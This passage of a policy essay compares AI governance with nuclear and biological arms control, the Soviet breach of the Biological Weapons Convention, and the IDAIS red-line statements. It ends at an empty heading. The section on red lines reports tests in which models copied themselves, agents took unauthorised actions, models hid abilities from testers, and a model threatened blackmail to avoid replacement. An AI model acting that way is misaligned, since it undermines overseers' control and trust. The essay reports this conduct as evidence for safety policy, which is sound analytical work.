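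The Soviets also had a more practical interest in stopping a race to build missile defences, because they feared that the United States would win it. On the American side, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together when it negotiated the treaty. These explanations are compatible with Adler's account. A government can want to stop a race without knowing which weapons to limit, and it can accept a theory more easily when acting on it would be useful.

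This matters for the common-ground claim because Kosygin's objection was ethical. The two governments never settled whether defence was more moral than attack, and the treaty did not require them to. But shared fear alone was not enough to produce the treaty, since for years it had led one side to want missile defences and the other to want limits on them.

### A shared monopoly

The superpowers may also have cooperated to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Coe and Vaynman (2015) develop this explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. Earlier scholars had described the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a cartel, in which the strong impose rules on the weak, or as a grand bargain that most states accept willingly. Coe and Vaynman combine the two. They argue that most states would rather renounce the bomb than live in a world where many countries have it,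 and that the superpowers coerce the few that want it anyway. Coercion is practical only if there are few such states, and both superpowers must take part because otherwise one could exploit the other's efforts.

One explanation is that the superpowers learned from their allies that a state with nuclear weapons is harder to lead. France became harder for Washington to lead once it had the bomb, and China broke with Moscow. Scheinman (2021) also stresses China's first test in 1964, which alarmed the Johnson administration. Soviet leaders saw the advantage of a treaty that would keep Germany and Japan from getting nuclear weapons. Nuti doubts that France and China were decisive. He argues that Germany was the main Soviet concern throughout, and that American policy changed mostly because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States. The Berlin and Cuban crises had shown both governments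 how dangerous it was to let more people control nuclear weapons.

If Nuti is right, fear of catastrophe and the wish for a monopoly were closely connected. Each new nuclear power would reduce the superpowers' influence and add another government that could start a war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone is therefore not enough to separate the two motives.

The wish to protect a shared monopoly explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty well, but it only partly explains the test ban and does not explain the limits that the superpowers placed on themselves. The hotline protected no monopoly, and the 1972 agreements restricted only the two countries that signed them. The test ban reduced fallout, but it also made testing harder for newcomers, and Kennedy told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest. France and China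 refused to sign the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere.

In return, the nuclear powers promised states without the bomb that they would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though Gibbons (2021) repeats the description of this pledge as "watered down". The bargain has held surprisingly well, but it depends on the great powers putting control of nuclear technology ahead of selling it. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that fewer countries can acquire what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers act as a cartel, and that intense competition between great powers makes such cartels harder to maintain. Gibbons gives the example of Egypt, which has arranged Russian and Chinese help with a planned reactor while refusing the stricter inspections that many other states accept. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower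 Nuclear Cooperation* also describes growing rivalry as a threat to the whole system.

Under an AI agreement on the same model, the United States and China would keep the most powerful systems and ask other states to do without them. Those states might accept this if they feared the spread of dangerous AI more than they resented the two countries' privilege. But they would have good reason to ask whether the agreement was meant to keep them safe or to protect the American and Chinese lead.

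### Comparing nuclear weapons with AI

Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in 2023 that nuclear arms control offers lessons for preventing an AI arms race. That year António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which conducts nuclear inspections. The nuclear comparison is weakest on the fifth level of agreement, checking compliance.

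Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 military technologies and found that two properties were important for cooperation. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. The second is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspectors learn more secrets when its use is widespread.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
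|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: states could choose between several ways of checking | Warships and aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or on limited access |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states accepted intensive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: states reached almost no agreements |

AI software belongs at the bottom right. The same software can help a pharmacist and a weapons designer, and inspectors who examined it closely might learn the secrets of the company and the army that use it. Nobody can count copies of a file the way a satellite can count missile silos. In Coe and Vaynman's model, τ would be very low.

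The hardware is more like nuclear material. Training a frontier model takes large data centres and advanced chips that only a few companies can make, so states could count chips much as inspectors account for uranium. This would help, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. People with a copy of a finished model can also run it on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it.

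Private ownership is another, smaller difference. Governments owned the warheads and missiles, whereas companies build most frontier models and earn money from them. States can still bind private companies, since international inspectors already visit privately owned reactors. But a state is less likely to want to restrict a commercially valuable technology, and the superpowers gave up no market when they stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere.

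Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University reject the nuclear comparison more generally in a Chinese-language article, *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy*. They argue that AI and nuclear technology both being disruptive shows only that each stands out from the other technologies of its own time, not that the two are alike. They think AI is more like solar power, which spreads through many independent users, than like nuclear power, which needs central control. They warn that treating AI as a weapon would encourage secrecy and damage the open sharing of software on which much of its progress depends.

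Su and Jia also argue that nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they may not know where to find it, whereas neither regulators nor developers can foresee the dangers of AI, which they call common ignorance. The nuclear powers could compete and still cooperate against proliferation because they knew which outcome they had to prevent. Su and Jia see no such agreed limit for AI. They add that events such as the Cuban missile crisis had pushed states to control nuclear risks, and that AI had not yet caused such a crisis.

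The Baruch Plan's failure less than a year and a half after the bombing of Hiroshima shows that a demonstrated harm is not enough to bring about cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis showed two leaders how they could lose control of events even though neither wanted war. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect if both governments agreed on what had caused it, but it could make cooperation harder if they suspected each other.

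Su and Jia say the second error is to treat the United States and China as a new pair of Cold War superpowers. The American and Chinese economies depend heavily on each other, unlike the American and Soviet economies, which had few ties, and many other states and companies matter in AI. Su and Jia accuse American hawks of deliberately using the comparison to rally the public behind a harder line on China. They also criticise an American rule of January 2025 that restricted exports of advanced chips and models, which they see as a repeat of Cold War methods. They argue that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models openly, showed that a blockade could not work. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 but kept other export controls.

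Su and Jia still want international cooperation on AI safety, involving more countries and organisations, with rules that can change quickly. Their argument is less convincing when they ask experts to calm the public. If the dangers of AI can't be foreseen, nobody can be sure that the public is exaggerating them. They suggest comparing AI with the internet, biotechnology, electricity or food safety instead, but these comparisons have faults too. For example, food regulators can recall a bad product, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

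They also warn that the nuclear comparison could start the race it is supposed to prevent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised only states that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1 January 1967 as nuclear powers. China, which first tested a bomb little more than two years before that deadline, is one of the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. A government that expects an AI treaty to set a similar cutoff has a reason to try to qualify before it takes effect.

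## The Biological Weapons Convention and its secret violation

On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty to ban biological weapons. The two drafts were identical, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. At about the same time, the Soviet government secretly decided to expand its biological weapons programme. The biological weapons treaty covered something neither side could observe, whereas the nuclear treaties mostly covered things each side could observe from a distance. It therefore shows what agreement on values achieves without any means of checking.

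### Why the superpowers could agree

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and kept only defensive research. He warned that such weapons could cause uncontrollable global epidemics. His officials also doubted that they were much use in war, because germs take days to make soldiers ill, vary in effect with wind and sunlight, and can infect the army that released them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and developing germ weapons risked showing poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

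Moral revulsion at biological weapons made the ban easier, but that revulsion was much older than Nixon's decision in 1969. What was new that year was the American judgement that the weapons were not worth having. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, explains that the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited the use of biological weapons, though not their possession. Several governments that condemned the weapons went on making them for decades, and the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

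Britain had proposed a treaty covering biological weapons but not chemical weapons, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union opposed this until March 1971 and then presented its own draft. The treaty required little sacrifice from the United States, at least, because Nixon had already given up biological weapons.

### What the treaty bans

Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. Its preamble calls the use of biological weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Under Article I, states may never develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article II gave states nine months to destroy what they had or turn it to peaceful uses.

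The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may lawfully grow a strain of anthrax to test a vaccine, but growing the same strain for a bomb breaks the treaty. The equipment also reveals little about its purpose. Lewis (2026) recounts in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that earlier negotiators even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

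The convention has no inspectors or other system of verification. A state that suspects another of a violation can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders had strong reason to fear epidemics, yet they still sought to use disease as a weapon. Between 1918 and 1922 the country had 20 to 30 million cases of typhus, and about one patient in ten died, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The first Soviet biological weapons programme, which began in the late 1920s, used natural germs that had caused devastating epidemics in those earlier years.

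The second programme relied on genetic engineering. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that biological weapons needed the new techniques. According to Zilinskas, a top-secret order of 1971 called for an organisation named Biopreparat, though the Federation of American Scientists' page *Biopreparat* dates its establishment to 1973. Outsiders knew Biopreparat as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. It did make them, and about half its staff worked on cures and antidotes, but the other half developed weapons.

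Biopreparat had some forty facilities, including a dozen major complexes, and the armed forces had their own laboratories. About 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff worked in the whole Soviet program over 65 years, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the program as by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken.

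In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. American intelligence suspected a leak, but for years some Western scientists found the official story plausible. When the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were able to investigate in the city in the early 1990s, they found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Farther south, animals had died along the same line. The line matched the wind direction just before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

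Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He was the first person to defect from the programme, and his account convinced British and American officials that it was far larger than they had thought. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's regional chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. In 1992, as president of Russia, he ordered an end to the programme and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention.

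Following Yeltsin's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s after disputes over access to Russian military laboratories. Senior officials under Vladimir Putin have called the Soviet programme purely defensive. Zilinskas reports that the military institutes remain closed to outsiders and suspects that parts of the offensive programme have continued.

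### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, before their conversion to cancer research had really begun, he complained that he had been shown too little. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed scientists from the Soviet programme, all of whom had attended KGB briefings on continuing American weapons research. The KGB told them that the Pentagon had closed its own laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies, a claim that visits to the closed army laboratories could not disprove.

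American intelligence encouraged the mistake by spreading false stories, partly through a Soviet general working for the Americans, that the United States was still making such weapons in secret. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's conclusion that this may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Since 1949, the Soviet Union had also falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in Korea, according to testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

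But fear of American cheating only partly explains the programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had really stopped, but may not have told everyone below them. Several people also gained from the programme. Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, but that one weapon would get full support. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, had to defend his programme from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The programme may also have helped Leonid Brezhnev reassure opponents of better relations with the West.

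None of these motives required a different view of whether plague is bad. Smirnov himself was an expert in military medicine. The two governments condemned the same catastrophe in the same words, yet the Soviet Union spent the next two decades preparing to cause it. They agreed completely at the first of the five levels, and at the fourth they had agreed on a definite measure, a total ban. They had nothing at the fifth, which allowed the Soviet Union to break the ban and left the United States no way to prove its own innocence.

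### Whether the norm still had an effect

Defenders of the convention can reply that it made biological weapons harder to develop and less useful, even for a state that broke it. The Soviet Union kept its biological programme more secret than its nuclear one because the biological programme was about to become illegal. This secrecy restricted who could work on the programme or know about it. Soviet leaders also could not threaten anyone with the weapons without revealing them, so the weapons were of little use as a deterrent.

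In 1938, Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons against an aggressor who used them first. Zilinskas reports that other Soviet leaders already considered this a gross indiscretion, so some of the stigma against such weapons was much older than the convention.

Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control gives an idea of how strong a norm has to be. Take the earlier example, with its 10% chance that secret arming succeeds, but suppose that nobody can detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A state then keeps its promise only when

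10% × 10 (value of the deal) ≥ 10% × 50 (value of the weapon) − cost of the attempt

The left side is 1, so the cost must rise from 1 to at least 4. Alternatively, the cost could stay at 1 if the norm reduced the weapon's value from 50 to 20. A norm that only doubled the cost would make cheating less attractive but wouldn't stop it.

Real governments don't have such figures, but the calculation fits the mixed record. Most states never built these weapons, and no government openly claims to have them today. The norm was probably enough to restrain countries that saw little military value in germs, but it did not restrain a government that expected large gains, believed its rival was cheating, and could keep secrets more easily than a country with a free press. Soviet secrecy also harmed people outside the leadership, since doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat patients without being told what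 had happened.

### The attempt to add verification

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to make compliance easier to check. By 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted visits to them, and an international body could have investigated suspected violations. That July the United States rejected the draft and said no amendments could make it acceptable.

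American officials gave two main reasons. They thought the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons laboratory can look like any other. The visits could also, they thought, expose American biodefences and drug companies' trade secrets. They also feared for American export controls, which Iran and some other countries wanted the protocol to loosen. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder to hide.

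Both American objections can be true at once. An inspector may see enough of a drug factory to learn how it makes a product, but not enough to be sure that nobody makes weapons there at night. Defensive research is also hard to distinguish from weapons work. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Both projects were meant to study possible attacks, a purpose that a Soviet official could also have claimed for Biopreparat.

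Donald Trump seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification in September 2025, when he promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He spent less than two minutes on it, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to use the opening rather than dwell on the details. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* presented the issue as a matter of mutual survival that the two countries could discuss despite the war in Ukraine, which is also the argument for treating AI catastrophe as common ground. But software can only analyse the information it gets, so somebody still has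 to persuade governments to open their laboratories.

The convention's members have spent four years discussing how to strengthen it. A working group is due to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, the group had only five days of negotiations left, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but remained deeply divided over transfers of biological materials and technology. Some wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, and others wanted to keep the right to refuse dangerous exports. This dispute is about trade and development, and both sides can abhor biological weapons equally.

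Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with a path towards stronger verification still under discussion. António Guterres asked the delegates to reach consensus that week. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) wants any new measures to cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture as well as threats to people.

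### How far AI resembles biological weapons

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that states begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). States have already promised never to make these weapons by any method, so a new promise would add little unless it came with specific duties for AI companies or a way to check compliance. Lewis considers such an agreement unrealistic, partly because remote verification is difficult without consent.

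AI has the features that made the convention hard to enforce. Outsiders can hardly tell its civilian uses from its military ones, and a finished model is even easier to hide than a fermentation plant. Private companies also do much of the most advanced work. The KGB's story about American companies was false, but a government that told a similar story about AI today would have more evidence to cite, since AI companies do work with armed forces.

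NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* warns that suspicion could escalate in a similar way if the United States tries to keep China away from the most powerful AI. Chinese leaders may then start to suspect American intentions on biological weapons too, whatever Washington tells them. This is speculative, but Soviet officials drew a comparable conclusion from much weaker evidence.

Other features make AI harder to control by agreement. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his own officials thought nearly useless, whereas armies and businesses expect a great deal from AI. AI also doesn't arouse anything like the old revulsion against spreading disease. A ban on all powerful AI would therefore mean giving up far more than the 1972 ban did, and many people would see nothing shameful in breaking it.

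An agreement on AI may be easier to uphold in two respects. First, states could at least count the chips used for training, whereas a hidden stock of anthrax can start from a single vial. Second, governments have a stronger selfish reason to prevent loss of control than to keep a promise about germs, because a secret germ program gives them a weapon, while losing control of their own AI gains them nothing. They can still take the risk by hurrying, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a weapons laboratory inside a large city.

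Western governments learned the real size of the Soviet programme largely because one of its directors defected. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI systems did most of the research, which would leave fewer people who could reveal it.

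## Joint statements by Chinese and Western AI scientists

Since October 2023, some of the best-known AI scientists in China and the West have met five times, and each time they have signed a joint statement on preventing catastrophe. These meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), are a track II dialogue, like the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. Chinese and Western AI scientists can speak more freely than the biologists in the Soviet weapons programme, who understood its dangers better than almost anyone but could not discuss them with foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote in 2024 that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists shared the Western concern about extreme risks.

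Four scientists convened the first meeting and have signed all five statements. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also at Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The table lists some of the others who attended the first four meetings.

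| Meeting | Signatories based in China | Signatories based elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Zhang Hongjiang (Beijing Academy of AI) | Dawn Song, Gillian Hadfield, Max Tegmark |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Fu Ying (former diplomat), Xue Lan (Tsinghua), Zhang Peng (head of Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance) | Geoffrey Hinton, Toby Ord |
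| Venice, September 2024 | Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | Hinton, Mary Robinson (former president of Ireland), Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Wei Kai (CAICT, a state research academy), Zhu Yibo (Stepfun) | Hinton, Bowman, Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |

### The first statement

The Ditchley Park meeting took place shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The 19 people who signed its statement wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted independent auditors to examine frontier models and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Developers would have to shut down any system that crossed certain red lines, along with all its copies, but the statement did not specify the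 red lines.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement in English and Chinese, with slight differences between the two texts. The English text states that AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while the Chinese text has "will". The English text requires advanced AI to follow "appropriate norms and values", and the Chinese text refers to social norms and values. Neither specifies whose values these are, which leaves a central question of AI ethics open.

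The scientists also mentioned misinformation, and the danger that AI could weaken existing institutions even if it did what its designers wanted. In Beijing five months later, they left out both of these subjects, as well as the reference to values and the automatic shutdown, but they named some red lines for the first time.

### The five Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, which the signatories described as a list to build on:

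- *Autonomous replication or improvement:* no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- *Power seeking:* no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- *Assisting weapon development:* no system should make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
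- *Cyberattacks:* no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- *Deception:* no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The wording on replication, cyberattacks and deception covers what a system can do, so a model that could copy itself would break the rule even if it had never tried. This makes the rule stricter but also easier to test, because testers can ask the model to try.

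Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could replicate themselves. They connected models to software that let them run commands on a computer, told them to copy themselves, and counted a success when a separate copy was running. In March 2025 they reported that 11 of 32 systems had succeeded. That summer the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for several dangers, including self-replication. It found that none had crossed its own red lines, though some had passed its early-warning level for replication. The two teams used different thresholds, and the Beijing statement doesn't settle which was right. Copying accessible files is also much easier than stealing them from a guarded server and finding somewhere to run them.

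Self-improvement is harder to judge because of the wording on human approval and help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. An engineer who starts a month of automated research with one command has explicitly approved it. But if nobody understands the changes the AI then makes to its successor, this approval gives little of the control the signatories presumably wanted.

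A tester could check for power seeking by giving an agent (an AI system that acts on its own) a small task, leaving an administrator's password where the agent will find it, and seeing whether the agent uses it. On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents during controlled cyber tests. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) recounts that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and that the actions caused no known harm. Whether any of these actions crossed the Beijing line depends on what the agents gained and on how "unduly" is interpreted. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish its task sooner has increased its power, but most people would want to know how much it took, and from whom, before calling this a step towards catastrophe.

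To test whether AI models assist with weapons, researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with people who have only the internet. By 2026 such studies had found that AI helped substantially with planning virology experiments and could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. That is close to the statement's line and possibly over it, although making a weapon takes more than a good laboratory protocol. The statement does not define "substantially". A model that doubles an expert's chance of success from 20% to 40% is far more dangerous than one that doubles a novice's from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

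The line on cyberattacks is the most outdated. Testers can measure an AI's ability to carry out such attacks fairly well by letting it attack a copy of a company's network. By April 2026 the IDAIS signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They proposed that trusted defenders get early access, so that they could repair the weaknesses first, and that developers check the identity of other users, but they didn't ask developers to withdraw the systems. This makes sense, because finding weaknesses takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair them or to steal. But it departs from the Beijing wording, which says nobody should have a system with this ability. Attackers increasingly use AI in real operations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, though an attack that people direct doesn't by itself show that the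 AI could have carried it out alone.

The other four lines depend on the deception line, since tests for them are of little use if a system can hide its abilities. Casper and colleagues describe this as a major practical problem by 2026, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. A test can show that a system has crossed the deception line but not that it hasn't, since a perfect deceiver would pass. Researchers can study the problem indirectly by training a model to conceal an ability and seeing whether colleagues who haven't been told about it discover it.

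The signatories said developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. They repeated the call for a third of research budgets. They also wanted states to shut a country's AI products out of world markets unless an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard. On paper, they reached all five levels of agreement, including a stated sacrifice and a form of checking. But most of them would not have to make the sacrifice themselves, and nobody at the meeting could grant an auditor access to China or the United States.

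### Venice and the problem of checking

In Venice, the scientists moved from setting limits on AI to discussing how to verify that AI stays within them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

One proposal is a set of emergency agreements. Each state would have an AI safety authority, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would register models, report incidents and prepare plans for a severe accident. They would also agree on tripwires, which are levels of danger that trigger a response decided in advance.

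Under the proposed "Safety Assurance Framework", the requirements on developers would rise with the capability of their models. A model below an early-warning threshold, set short of a red line, would need only limited testing. Above the threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe, like those engineers already write for other hazardous systems. Independent auditors would check the argument, and states could forbid further training until experts had approved it. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that could shut a model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

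The remaining proposal is for many governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification. The scientists wanted methods that would let one state confirm another's claims about its AI, such as a claim to have declared all its large training runs. Possible methods include outside audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The scientists asked for methods that preserve privacy, which would ease Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that reveal too much. In 2024 the proposal was mostly to invent such methods.

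The scientists no longer asked for a fixed third of each developer's budget. They wanted the new funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research, a vaguer target that leaves open who pays. They also asked states to "carve out AI safety" as a field of academic and technical cooperation, apart from their rivalry over AI capabilities. This comes close to claiming that AI safety is common ground, but making it a request implies that states had not yet separated the two.

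### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai meeting focused on misaligned AI and on the deception that could hide its real goals. Earlier statements had placed these dangers mostly in the future, but in July 2025 the signatories wrote that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the "propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant in a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and in most runs it threatened to expose him. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result is better evidence that such behavior is possible than of how often it would occur.

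In Shanghai, the scientists called for developers to be required to test and monitor advanced models, for states to agree on red lines that others can verify, and for researchers to work on systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards. The *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, noted that much of this echoed the earlier statements but with more urgency. Concordia is not a neutral observer, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as a signatory too. Tse and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written two of the earliest arguments for common ground, and were now helping to make the agreement they had described.

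At the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, the signatories' main concern changed again, this time to terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. The signatories predicted that within a year groups with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears only as a warning near the end of the declaration.

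The proposed measures are more concrete than before. Governments and developers would set cyber-capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, under a "legal compact". Every company that makes synthetic DNA would have to screen its orders. Developers would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The statement gives the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate.

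Neither version of the London statement counts governments among the attackers. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua published with the English text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), defines non-state actors as those acting without a government's authorisation. Washington and Beijing accuse each other of hacking, so an agreement that covered their own operations would be much harder to reach. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. This discrepancy is unlikely to affect anyone's decision, but one like it in a treaty's thresholds would be a serious problem.

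### Singapore and the Global Call

More people took part in the Singapore Consensus than in IDAIS, but they only had to agree on priorities for research. Singapore invited more than 100 participants from 11 countries in April 2025, including representatives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit that February had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

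A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new version, with contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei as well as the American companies. Casper and colleagues added a fourth area, society's resilience, because misuse and accidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They argue that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of the resulting knowledge, puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. That helps explain why so many rivals could agree, but it also means the agreement did not reach the third level, at which parties accept a sacrifice. Casper and colleagues make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which rivals could not share without such a sacrifice.

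The 2026 priorities also cover sexual images of children, fake nude pictures, and chatbots that reinforce a user's harmful beliefs. The contributors considered the science of preventing child abuse images comparatively mature. All three problems are harms to individuals, closer to AI ethics than to catastrophe, so Chinese and Western experts can evidently agree on some questions about how AI should treat people.

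The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* went further, asking governments for an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with over 200 signatories, according to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025). The number of signatories later passed 300, including Yao, Xue, Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang, along with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The dangers they listed range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights.

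The call itself contains no red lines. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, offers examples without endorsing any of them:

- letting AI launch nuclear weapons
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI that passes itself off as human
- AI that generates child abuse images or secretly manipulates children
- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure

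Critics complained that the whole question was where the lines should be. Segerie, one of the lead organisers, replied that the published questions and answers include examples. One is a ban on mass surveillance, which the organisers support by citing the undefined and voluntary ban in UNESCO's Recommendation. But they warn that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views, so Yao's signature does not show that he wants to ban mass surveillance.

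The organisers also describe red lines as the lowest common denominator, on which even rival states can agree because they all want to avoid disasters. Some of their examples don't fit this description well. A government that watches its citizens closely, for instance, does not regard surveillance as a disaster. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* reaches similar prohibitions by starting from fundamental rights, which is a more natural reason to include surveillance. A follow-up report, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), discusses human rights and justice alongside loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

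### What the signatures are evidence of

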